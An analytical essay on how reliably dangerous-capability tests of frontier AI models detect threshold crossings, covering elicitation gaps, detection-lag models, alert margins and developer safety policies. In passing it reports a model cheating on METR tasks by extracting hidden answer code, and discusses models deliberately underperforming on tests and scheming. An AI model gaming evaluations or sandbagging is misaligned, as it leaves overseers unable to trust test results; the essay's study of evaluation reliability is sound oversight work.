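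Measured errors are even larger on long tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end was so high mainly because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail.

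These intervals also leave out uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that including this uncertainty widens the intervals by only 14%. But a systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A developer that set a threshold at eight hours, for example, would have to allow for both this possible error and the interval.

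### The elicitation gap

Sampling noise can raise or lower a score, but weak elicitation only lowers it. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's test result and its full ability.

Evaluators have recently measured the part of this gap that is due to limits on computation. Most tests stop a model after a set number of tokens, the word fragments that it reads and writes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, raised the limit on a set of hacking tasks to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after passing 10 million tokens. Its follow-up that July, *More compute, more capability*, estimates that the best models complete 80% of cyber tasks that are roughly 2 hours long with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and 80% of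 those that are 14 hours long with a limit of 50 million.

Raising the token limit improves scores much more in some subjects than in others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared scores at the token limits that published evaluations typically use with scores at much higher ones. The average gain was about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. It was less than 1.5 points on two software benchmarks and one medical one. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied a lot between models. Part of the difference between subjects also arises because software evaluations already allow millions of tokens. When AISI started from a limit of 1 million, it found gains of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks.

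Adding tasks doesn't correct this error, because a longer test measures the model's reduced success rate more precisely but doesn't raise it. Suppose a low token limit reduces the dangerous model's chance of solving each task from 0.6 to 0.45, a loss similar in size to the gaps on the harder benchmarks. With 40 tasks and an alert at 18, the miss rate rises from 1.9% to 44%. Doubling the test to 80 tasks and setting the alert at 36 leaves it at about 46%. With good elicitation, the same doubling would reduce the miss rate to 0.2%.

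### Can a test set an upper bound?

Some researchers, including Barnett and Thiergart (2024) in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude from this gap that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. They argue that a success proves the model has at least that much ability, but after a failure there is no principled way to tell whether the evaluators got the best out of it.

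Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw, in a security benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work, it exploited 71% of the flaws on one attempt and 100% over several. A model may also learn a missing skill from material it reads while working, and a test of its initial abilities won't detect that.

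The cost rule helps show how much this objection matters. Let q be the chance that elicitation fails so badly that a dangerous model scores like a safe one. Then a low score, on any number of tasks, cannot reduce the odds of danger below q times their prior value. If q is 20% and M is twenty times F, testing can clear a model only if its prior probability of danger was below 20%. If the prior was 50%, the developer would have to get q below 5% before testing could clear the model. So tests can still justify a release when danger was already unlikely, but they become less able to as models approach the threshold. The objection is strongest when q is both large and unknown.

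One reply is that evaluators only need to get more out of a model than an attacker could, not find its limit. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for misuse. Evaluators can test a version without safety training and can train it on the dangerous task, which a customer cannot do. This advantage disappears if someone steals the weights, and it may not hold against a state with its own experts. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the efforts of a motivated bad actor as the standard for elicitation, but acknowledges that further improvement is always possible and that how much effort is enough is an open question.

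Another response is to treat scores as lower bounds and add a margin. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends "conservative safety margins" for this reason. Choosing their size is difficult. AISI's measurements roughly show how much token limits lower scores, but no sensible margin would have covered a rise from 5% to 100%.

Evaluators can also check whether a score has stopped rising as they add computation. All six models in the study by McFadyen and colleagues levelled off early on the medical benchmark, which is some evidence of a ceiling, at least with those tools and prompts. On the hacking tasks, where a ceiling would be most useful, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

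*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports researcher Luca Righetti's view that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test probably doesn't pose the risk being tested. This seems to contradict Barnett and Thiergart, but both views can be right. A model is probably safe if it fails easy questions after evaluators have tried hard to elicit the capability, including through further training, but the same failure after an afternoon of simple prompts is very weak evidence of safety.

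For misuse, the objection makes testing harder but not useless. The objection is stronger for a model that might act against its developer, because such a model could use abilities that human evaluators had failed to draw out, or could deliberately do badly when it recognised a test.

In a safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. Part of the evidence was that the model had failed tests of stealth and of awareness of its own situation. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) asked whether those failures were more likely if the model lacked the abilities than if it had them, which is the comparison that Bayes' rule requires. They judged the tests moderate evidence that the model couldn't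 reliably do those particular tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities in actual use. They gave no numbers, partly because the tests overlapped and any probabilities would have been highly subjective.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also states that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out" a harmful capability. If so, a developer applying "cannot rule out" literally would have to hold back every model, including harmless ones. The standard works only if it states a probability, such as the 5% in the example, and the developer estimates q honestly.

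### Accuracy and time

More testing reduces both kinds of error. In the 40-task example with an alert at 18, doubling the number of tasks makes each roughly ten times rarer, as long as the tasks are independent and the elicitation is good. METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from more than four times the estimate to 2.3 times, though METR still called its intervals very wide.

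The main constraint is time. At 50 million tokens, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of 40 tasks would cost around $2,000, a small sum for a company that trains such models. But success rates rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled, so each further gain of that size requires runs twice as long. Someone also has to write the new tasks and measure how long people take to complete them.

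Tests with human participants are slower still. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three kinds of assessment. Developers can quickly compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model they consider safe. They can also test the new model for a particular skill that experts think an attacker lacks, or simulate much of an attack, for instance by having novices attempt the steps with and without the model. Simulation gives the most direct evidence but takes the longest. Reviewing the safety argument afterwards adds more time. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case took six people about a day a week for three months, and it was a single round with no reply from the company.

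A developer can save much of this time by starting with the quick tests and testing further only if the result is unclear. In the 40-task example with a prior of 50%, about seven models in eight score at most 15 or at least 21, and need no further testing to meet the 5% and 95% standards. The rest need more tasks or a better kind of test. Under the cost rule, the developer should hold them back until it has the results, so the models closest to the threshold face the longest delays.

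## How late repeated testing detects a crossing

Developers test one model after another, and each is usually more capable than the last. If evaluators miss a dangerous model, they may still catch its successor, but by then capability may be well past the danger threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical theory of this process that gives the expected detection lag for any arrangement of tests.

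They chose the numbers in their examples "purely for the purpose of illustration" and did not measure how sensitive any real set of tests is. The examples still show how the lag changes when testing is stronger at some levels of danger than at others.

### Levels of danger and rates of detection

The theory measures how dangerous an AI system is with one number, its danger level. This level runs from 0 to 10 in the examples and rises with each new system. Evaluators can't observe the true level, Y, but they have tests for every level, ordered by severity. Tests for levels above the system's own never detect danger, and tests at or below its level detect it only some of the time. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which a test detects danger, so it is a lower bound on the true level.

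The test sensitivity, r(u), measures how well the tests work at level u. It is a rate per level of danger, so it can be greater than 1. The tests have a probability of about r(u) × d of detecting danger in a thin slice of width d on the scale. For example, at a rate of 2, they have a 2% chance of detecting danger in a slice one hundredth of a level wide.

The estimate is x or lower only if no slice between x and Y produces a detection. For one slice, the probability of no detection is 1 − r(u) × d, which is very close to e^(−r(u) × d) when the slice is thin. Multiplying these probabilities over all the slices adds up the exponents, and as the slices get thinner the sum becomes an integral. The probability that the estimate is x or lower is therefore

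F(x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to Y.

Bova and colleagues derive the same formula from a differential equation. The estimate falls at x if tests at x detect the danger, which happens at rate r(x), and no test above x does, which has probability F(x). So the probability density of the estimate is F′(x) = r(x) × F(x). Dividing by F(x) gives (ln F(x))′ = r(x), and integrating from x up to Y, where F equals 1, gives the formula.

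### An even spread of tests

In the simplest case, the rate has the same value k at every level, and F(x) = e^(−k × (Y − x)). The bias, meaning the average amount by which the estimate falls short of the true level, is then

(1 − e^(−k × Y)) / k.

As Y grows, this approaches 1/k. The bias is smaller at the bottom of the scale only because the estimate can't go below 0, so the estimate for a system at level 1 can be at most one level too low.

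The main example compares a strong test suite, with a rate of 2, and a weak one, with a rate of 0.5. The danger threshold is at level 5. When a system reaches it, the strong suite underestimates the danger by 0.5 levels on average and the weak suite by 1.8, close to its limit of 2.

Evaluators detect the crossing when their estimate goes above 5. For a system at level Y, the probability that they haven't yet detected it is F(5) = e^(−k × (Y − 5)). The chance of missing the crossing altogether is this probability at the top of the scale, five levels past the threshold. It is e^(−10), or practically zero, for the strong suite and e^(−2.5), or 8%, for the weak one.

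For the lag, suppose that the danger level rises by one in each time step. If the scale had no upper end, the average lag would be 1/k steps. Counting only the crossings that evaluators detect by level 10 reduces it to

1/k − 5 × e^(−5k) / (1 − e^(−5k)),

which is 0.5 steps for the strong suite and about 1.5 for the weak one. The strong suite is four times as sensitive but only three times as fast, because the weak suite's average leaves out the 8% of crossings it never detects. The length of a step in months depends on how fast AI is progressing.

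The half-step lag understates the problem in practice, because the calculation assumes that danger rises smoothly and that evaluators test at every point along the way. Developers instead produce separate models with gaps between them. If one system is at level 5 and the next is at level 6, the strong suite has an 86% chance of catching the new system, but the weak suite has only a 39% chance. A developer with the weak suite will therefore probably clear its first dangerous system.

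### Tests that run out

Tests for more severe dangers are harder to build, so evaluators may have good tests only for the lower levels. In the next example, the rate in both suites drops to 0.1 above level 6. For the strong suite, the integral from the threshold to the top of the scale is 2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.4, so the chance of a miss is e^(−2.4), or 9%. For the weak suite, the integral is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, so the chance is 41%.

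However, the weak suite's average lag falls from about 1.5 steps to 1.27, even though testing hasn't improved. Many crossings that evaluators would have detected late are now misses, which the average excludes. Anyone who reports a detection lag should therefore also report the miss rate, or count every miss as a lag of five steps, the longest the scale allows, as in the last column of this table.

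| Tests | Chance of a miss | Average lag when detected | Average lag with misses as 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | under 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weak at every level | 8% | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Strong up to 6, then 0.1 | 9% | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Weak up to 6, then 0.1 | 41% | 1.27 | 2.79 |
| 0.1 up to 6, then strong | 0.03% | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 0.1 up to 6, then weak | 12% | 2.17 | 2.52 |

In the last two rows, evaluators concentrate on the highest dangers and neglect the rest. With the strong suite they almost always detect the crossing eventually, but they have less than a 10% chance of doing so before the system reaches level 6. They also get hardly any warning, because the system's estimated level is only about 1 on average when it reaches the threshold. If evaluators have no tests for the levels around the threshold, they can't detect the crossing until a system reaches the next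 level that they do test.

The result also depends on where the threshold is. Suppose it is at level 8 and tests are thin above level 6. Both suites then have an e^(−0.2), or 82%, chance of missing the crossing, since they differ only in tests for levels too low to matter. The average lag among detected crossings is only about one step, so the testing would look adequate if judged by that figure alone. Lowering the threshold to 3 helps because more tests can then detect the crossing. With the weak suite and thin tests above 6, the chance of a miss is 15%, compared with 41% for a threshold at 5. This is another reason to set an alert threshold below the danger threshold.

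### Bias and lag as separate failures

Bova and colleagues describe two ways testing can fail. The bias can increase quickly at higher levels of danger, and the detection lag can become long when evaluators focus on dangers below the threshold and neglect those above it.

A growing bias can look like a slowdown in AI progress. When the strong suite thins out above level 6, the average estimate rises from 5.5 to only 6.4 while the true level rises from 6 to 10. A developer that looked only at the estimates would conclude that progress had slowed by almost four-fifths, when it hadn't slowed. Bova and colleagues similarly warn that if people see smaller increases in danger after funding for tests has fallen, they can't tell whether the systems or the tests are responsible.

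Evaluators can avoid one failure and still have the other. If the rate is 2 up to the threshold and zero above it, the estimate is only half a level too low when a system reaches the threshold, but no test can detect the crossing. If the rate is 0.1 up to the threshold and 2 above it, evaluators detect the crossing after half a step on average, but the estimate at the threshold is almost four levels too low. The developer would then learn of the danger promptly, but would have had no earlier sign that it should start work on safeguards.

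### What racing does to the test budget

Competition can cause both failures. Releasing first brings users, who attract more users, so a developer that can guess its rival's release date has a deadline for its own evaluations. Bova and colleagues therefore simulate a developer that pays for many new tests at the start and far fewer as its systems become more capable. The bias shrinks for a while because the early tests cover dangers that systems haven't reached yet. Once the systems advance beyond what the tests cover, a large bias appears just past the threshold, and evaluators have very little chance of detecting the crossing. This is more dangerous after years of accurate estimates, because people have learned to trust the tests.

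The simulation assumes that spending on new tests falls, so it can't show that developers behave this way, but there is some evidence that they do. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some testers now get days with a model before release instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with usage limits, which prevents them from running large evaluations. Harder tests also cost more to make. The evaluation company EquiStamp was asked for a tougher version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that would use serious, unpublished security flaws. Its chief executive said the company would have to buy them on the exploit market, where a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

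The published testing periods are short, but they don't show a steady decline. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, reports that METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024 and spent three weeks on GPT-5 in 2025, while AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. The list is a rough guide, because it covers only disclosed periods and miclchen compiled it with an AI model and then spot-checked it. It also quotes Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, which states that Apollo Research gave no formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

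A sequel, *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025), calculated how a limited budget affects detection, using METR's time horizon in place of the earlier invented danger scale. It assumed that horizons would keep doubling about every seven months and simulated an evaluation every three months from 2025 to 2030. In METR's data, tasks that take a person twice as long typically cost about twice as much to run. AISI later found a similar pattern in its own cybersecurity tasks and METR's software tasks, where the computation a model needs rises roughly in proportion to human time, or somewhat more slowly.

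A full evaluation in this simulation has tasks ranging in length from those the model solves 90% of the time to those it solves 10% of the time. When money is short, evaluators drop the longest tasks first. Since the longest tasks account for most of the cost, a tenth of the full budget pays for tasks up to roughly a tenth of the full maximum length.

Bova compared two ways of estimating capability from the remaining tasks. One is a score that gives harder tasks more weight, which resembles the way most developers use benchmarks. Without the hardest tasks, even a very capable model can't get a high score, so evaluators detected the crossing late or never unless they had close to the full budget. The other is METR's method, which fits a logistic curve to success rates at different task lengths and estimates the horizon from that curve. With this method, evaluators detected the crossing on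 time even after large budget cuts.

This is a good argument for recording how hard each task is, but the simulation favors METR's method. The simulated models' success rates follow a logistic curve, as the method assumes. Bova also gave every curve the same slope, although the slopes in METR's data vary considerably. The threshold was a horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, about 291 hours, and an evaluator with only short tasks would have to extrapolate a long way to reach it.

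Evaluators can also save money by keeping the long tasks but limiting the computation for each attempt, and METR's method doesn't correct for this limit. The model runs out of tokens on the longest tasks, and these attempts count as real failures when the curve is fitted. This is why the horizons in AISI's cyber tests rose so much when the token limit was raised. No model AISI tested could finish a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

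### Dividing the effort

Bova and colleagues find that if evaluators spend a limited budget on tests close to the current frontier, where new systems are most likely to be, they underestimate the level of danger by more and more over time. They choose where to put new tests from their estimate of the current level. Because that estimate is too low, they put the tests too low as well, which makes the next estimate too low. If they instead concentrate tests on the threshold, they can't see systems approaching it, and they may even cut spending on tests because they have found so little danger.

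They advise dividing each period's budget between the current frontier and higher levels of danger. Covering more levels lowers the testing rate at each one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system is at level 4, the threshold is at 5, and evaluators can test two levels at a rate of 2.5 each or four levels at 1.25 each.

If evaluators put all their effort into levels 2 to 4, they underestimate the current system by only 0.4 levels on average, but they can't detect a crossing. If they put it all into levels 5 to 7, they miss fewer than 1% of crossings, but their estimate stays at 0 until a system passes the threshold. If they divide the effort equally between the two ranges, the bias at level 4 is 0.9, and they miss 8% of crossings and detect the rest an average of 0.6 steps late. Dividing the effort gives useful early estimates and a good chance of detection. The example is somewhat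 optimistic because it assumes that tests cost the same at every level. If the higher tests cost more, evaluators get less sensitivity for the same money and have to choose more carefully.

Bova and colleagues also advise against delay. Evaluators who start late have less time to build the same tests. They have fewer past results to show how fast danger is rising, so they are more likely to build tests for the wrong levels.

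### Where the assumptions fail

A single scale describes general ability better than it describes danger. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the scores of 96 configurations of leading models on twelve benchmarks, including tests of academic knowledge, coding and professional work. One dimension accounted for 79% of the variation in the scores, partly because newer models tend to do better on everything. Even so, several dimensions predicted scores on a held-out benchmark slightly better than one did, at least with the linear methods that fitted best.

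None of those benchmarks measured dangerous capabilities, where the differences matter more. A model could be past the threshold in cybersecurity and far below it in biology, so evaluators need at least one scale for each field. Even separate scales would not measure how dangerous abilities combine. Bova and colleagues expect the greatest risks from systems that combine several, such as long-term planning and scheming, but they leave the extension to several scales for future work.

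The theory also assumes that tests never produce false positives. The estimate is the highest level at which any test detects danger, so a single false positive can determine it. Suppose tests above a system's true level produce false positives at a rate of 0.1 per level. For a safe system, the tests between levels 5 and 10 then have a 39% chance (1 − e^(−0.5)) of producing at least one false positive. Adding tests for severe dangers would reduce misses but also increase these false positives.

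False positives are common enough to make a result unusable. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that showed the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and leaving out those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That conclusion is reasonable for a model close to the trend, but the trend can't show whether a model has jumped ahead of it.

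Because a warning can be a false positive, people also have a reason to dismiss real warnings. Bova and colleagues point out that a team close to a deadline may spend its remaining time explaining away a warning. The detection lag is then short, but the developer still treats the system as safe.

Bova and colleagues also assume that test results persist from one system to the next. If a test fails to detect a danger in one system, it will fail on all later systems, so only tests for newly reached levels can provide new information. They chose this rule mainly because it simplifies the calculation, and they describe an alternative in which every new system gets a fresh result on all tests above the current estimate.

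The chance of missing a crossing depends heavily on whether results persist from one system to the next. Suppose a developer with the weak suite tests five systems, at levels 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. If results persist, the chance of missing the crossing in all five is 8%. If results are fresh, evaluators get another chance to detect every danger with each system. The exponents for the five systems then add up to 0.5 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 7.5, and the chance of a miss falls below 0.1%. But fresh results also make false alarms more likely. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per level, the chance of at least one false alarm across five safe systems in a row is 92%.

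Real results are probably somewhere between these extremes. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tasks, so results don't persist completely. This is also evidence against a strict order of tests, in which a more capable system can do everything a less capable one can. But some causes of failure do persist, such as a token limit that is too low for a long task, which will probably be too low for the next model as well.

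Newer models also gain more from extra computation than older ones. Tests with a fixed token limit therefore underestimate each generation by more than the last if neither the tests nor the limit changes, and the bias doesn't settle at 1/k as it does in the simplest case. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of computation, and using the same range when comparing generations. This would at least let a developer see the gap widening.

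The most serious problem is that a single cause can make many tests fail together. The formula multiplies the chances of no detection at different levels as if they were independent, but poor elicitation limits the whole suite. A system that deliberately underperforms has the same effect, and Bova and colleagues list this among the reasons why sensitivity may fall as systems become more capable. With a 20% chance of such a failure, the strong suite's chance of missing the crossing rises from practically zero to about 20%.

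## How often to test and how much margin to leave

Late detection does no harm if the developer has left enough margin between the alert threshold and the danger threshold. The margin needed depends on how fast models improve, how often the developer tests them, and how long it takes to evaluate a model and put safeguards in place.

### The timing condition

Suppose the developer measures capability on a scale where progress appears as regular doublings, such as the time horizon. Let D be the danger level, A the alert level and T the doubling time. Getting from A to D takes log₂(D/A) doublings, so the lead time is log₂(D/A) × T. In the worst case, models reach the alert level the day after a round of tests. The developer then waits a full evaluation interval I for the next round, spends a time E on the evaluation, and needs a response time R to get the safeguards working. They are ready in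 time if

log₂(D/A) × T ≥ I + E + R.

An alert set at a quarter of the danger level leaves two doublings of capability before a model becomes dangerous. A developer that tests every 6 months and takes 1 month to evaluate and 5 months to respond needs 12 months of lead time. If capability doubles every 7 months, the developer has 14 months, which is enough. If capability doubles every 4 months, the developer has only 8, and its safeguards may arrive 4 months after the first dangerous model. It would then have to set the alert at an eighth of the danger level to have 12 months.

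| Doubling time | Lead time from an alert at a quarter | Spare or missing | Alert level that gives 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 2 spare | about 30% of the danger level |
| 6 months | 12 months | none | a quarter |
| 4 months | 8 months | 4 missing | an eighth |
| 3 months | 6 months | 6 missing | a sixteenth |

The rule in this example therefore depends on a doubling time of at least six months. Measured doubling times have changed in the past, so it is risky for the developer to leave this assumption unstated.

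The developer may be lucky with its timing. With four-month doublings, the safeguards are ready in time only if the next round comes within two months of models reaching the alert level. If models are equally likely to reach that level at any point in the six months between rounds, the rule fails two times in three.

Testing every two months instead of every six would also fix the rule, since 2 + 1 + 5 = 8. But once the doubling time falls below three months, an alert at a quarter comes too late even with continuous testing, because evaluation and response together take six months, which is longer than two doublings.

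Errors in the tests also use up the margin. If evaluators miss the model in one round and catch its successor in the next, the developer loses another six months. It then needs 18 months of lead time, so even with seven-month doublings the alert would have to be set at about a sixth of the danger level. Weak elicitation can use up even more of the margin. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, a low token limit cut the length of task that the best models could reliably complete from about 14 hours to 2. With a sevenfold error like that, a model that appeared to be at a quarter of the danger level would really be at 1.75 times the danger level.

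The response time has the greatest effect, because the alert level must halve for each doubling time added to the delay. Some safeguards take years. In 2023, Anthropic sketched the security it might need for much more capable models, and expected the work to require new research and "multiple years of advance planning". With a response time of two years and the other numbers unchanged, the alert would have to be at about 1/22 of the danger level with seven-month doublings, and about 1/215 with four-month doublings. If the danger level were a time horizon of 300 hours, the second alert would go off at less than an hour and a half.

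An alert that early is hardly a test result any more, so for the slowest safeguards it makes more sense to start work on a fixed date than to wait for a model to reach some score. Anthropic has done this to some extent. It set itself the goal, in a public roadmap, of launching long-term research projects on protection against the best-resourced attackers, and had launched them by April 2026.

### The price of an earlier alert

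An alert threshold below the danger threshold is meant to go off for models that aren't dangerous yet. Strictly speaking, these are all false alarms, and a lower threshold produces more of them. Suppose a developer releases a new model every three months and capability doubles every seven months. Four or five harmless models will trigger an alert set at a quarter of the danger level before a dangerous one appears, and seven will trigger an alert set at an eighth. A developer that held back all of these models would soon abandon the rule. An alert should therefore start work on safeguards, and the developer should hold models back only once the safeguards are late or the danger threshold is close.

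Preparing too early still has a downside. If progress is slow, moving the alert from a quarter to an eighth means that the safeguards are ready seven months sooner, with nothing yet to protect against. If doublings take four months, the earlier alert prevents an average of 1.3 months in which a dangerous model has no adequate safeguards, but adds 2.7 months of unneeded safeguards.

Suppose an unprotected month is twenty times as costly as an unneeded one, and s is the probability of four-month doublings, with seven-month doublings as the only alternative. The earlier alert is then worth its cost if

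s × (20 × 1.3 − 2.7) > (1 − s) × 7,

which holds when s is above roughly 23%. If an unprotected month is a hundred times as costly, the figure falls to about 5%. All of this assumes that the developer keeps going when its safeguards are late. If it can be relied on to stop, it can afford a later alert, and it pays for the mistake with a longer pause.

Measurement error also causes ordinary false alarms. Suppose a test's errors have a standard deviation of one doubling. The 95% interval then extends by a factor of about four each way, which is close to how far METR's early interval for Claude Opus 4.5 extended upward. Lowering the alert from a quarter of the danger level to an eighth raises the chance that a model at a sixteenth of the danger level sets it off from 2% to 16%. It also reduces the chance that a model right at the danger level stays below the alert from 2% to about 0.1%.

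If an alert goes off and further analysis shows that the model is still far from dangerous, Google DeepMind allows itself to update the alert threshold. This avoids repeated alarms about similar models, but raising the threshold also shortens the warning for the next model. Raising it from an eighth to a quarter, for example, shortens the warning by one doubling.

### Margins measured in compute

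In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic warned that a developer could easily overshoot a threshold because models come in discrete sizes, testing them during training is difficult, and serious evaluations take a long time. It measured progress in effective compute, roughly the computation a model would have needed if training methods hadn't improved. Anthropic promised to run tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

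Anthropic intended its tests to trigger when a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the danger threshold. In the worst case, a model passes the alert level just after one round of tests, and its effective compute has grown fourfold by the next. That leaves a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, within which training can continue while the evaluators work. The margin didn't need to cover the time to prepare the next set of safeguards, because Anthropic committed to stop training if they weren't ready.

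A margin of 1.5x doesn't last long in the middle of a training run. If computing power stays constant, a model that reaches the test point after two months will use up the margin in one more. Models also tend to score lower before the later stages of training, and Anthropic wanted the margin to help cover that error too.

In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one field to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict the size of any buffer with its techniques. It considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. The policy's second version, in October 2024, kept the fourfold interval but replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how much models would improve before the next round of tests. Anthropic explained in the changelog that the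 science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the buffer confidently.

The same revision lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed testing. Under the timing condition, if tests are three months further apart, the alert must be set lower by a factor of about 1.3 with seven-month doublings, or 1.7 with four-month doublings. Anthropic instead dropped the numerical margin when it lengthened the interval. The longer interval was reasonable, but without a number, nobody outside the company could check whether the margin was still large enough.

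The version in force from May 2025 also set a target for evaluation time. Anthropic wanted to finish testing and reach a decision ideally within about a month after a model became "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. If the alert were two doublings below danger and each doubling took four months, there would be eight months between the alert and danger. Subtracting the six months and the month for evaluation would leave one month for the safeguards. For a model just below a threshold, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer had the option, but not the obligation, to limit the increase to less than fourfold until the safeguards were in place. This rule is sensible because a fixed step is most dangerous when little margin remains.

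Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its compute interval was as large as Anthropic's whole buffer. It promised an "adequate safety buffer" to cover the gap between rounds of testing but gave no figure for it. OpenAI had the shortest interval. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, quotes the company's December 2023 plan to evaluate its models at every twofold increase in effective compute during training.

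These steps can be converted to months using an example from Anthropic in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year. Both rates are illustrative rather than measured.

| Plan | Step | Months at 9× a year | Months at 81× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2× | 3.8 | 1.9 |
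| Anthropic, 2023 to 2025 | 4× | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6× | 9.8 | 4.9 |

At the slower rate, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would usually have reached their three- or six-month time limits before their compute steps. The compute steps mattered mainly for unusually large training runs and periods of faster progress.

### From test intervals to release dates and reports

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since stopped requiring tests each time compute grows by a set amount. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets deadlines for publishing risk assessments but no fixed interval for the tests behind them. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and the internal ones that add significantly to certain risks. Since July 2026, a report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. The latest report may therefore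 be seven months out of date shortly before the next one appears, which is enough time for one doubling at the slower rate in the worked example and almost two at the faster rate.

Updates between reports are meant to fill that gap. When Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. For an internal model, it has 30 days after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from AI research or from acting against the company's wishes. This deadline doesn't limit the detection lag, because Anthropic could meet it even if the model had crossed the line months before the company determined that it had.

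Outside review comes even later, so it can correct Anthropic's reasoning but often can't warn the company before a decision. Anthropic sends the Risk Report to its outside reviewers after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and within a week of submitting it to the board. It asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic hopes to have them finish before the board considers the report, but doesn't yet require this. The review is compulsory only if the company has made significant redactions to a report on models that have crossed its threshold for automated AI research, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one.

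Google DeepMind now carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model externally. For later versions, it repeats the assessment only if performance has risen materially and the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It bases this decision partly on general benchmarks and light automated tests, which it runs on various checkpoints after a round of post-training. It designs its alert thresholds to give warning before the next full assessment, so it has to guess how capable the next release will be, and the date of that release depends on its product plans.

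OpenAI has also moved towards testing by release. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it meets its legal obligations, OpenAI evaluates models before deployment and may assess risk at other stages too. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it promises to publish its findings with each frontier model release. Its example of a safety margin is treating a threshold as crossed when it can't rule this out. That margin protects against misjudging the model it has just tested, but gives no extra time to prepare for the next one unless the company also starts its safeguards at the same point.

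That time matters because safeguards can be slow to put in place even when a company gives them priority. Eleven days after OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, a significant number of the model's training and research jobs were still on hold pending more secure systems. A developer with no lead time left has to hold work back in this way.

### Months, compute or versions

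Anyone can check whether a developer has kept to an interval set in months. Testing at fixed intervals also catches gains that come without a new model, such as when users find better prompts or build better tools around an existing one. However, six months allows less than one doubling if capability doubles every seven months, but one and a half if it doubles every four. A time limit also doesn't account for a single large jump, because a developer could train a model with ten times the effective compute of the last one and not have to test it until the six months are up.

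Scheduling tests by compute makes them more frequent when progress is faster, as the table shows, and forces a test during a very large training run. But it can miss gains from fine-tuning, tools and longer reasoning, which don't require a larger training run. Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind added a time limit for such gains, and Anthropic said it used calendar time because it had no metric for them. Effective compute is also hard to measure. By 2025, Anthropic was inferring it from performance on automated tests in fields relevant to the risks. If models are already close to the maximum score on those tests, a fourfold increase in effective compute may barely raise their scores, and the full round of testing won't start. An average over several fields can also hide a jump in one of them.

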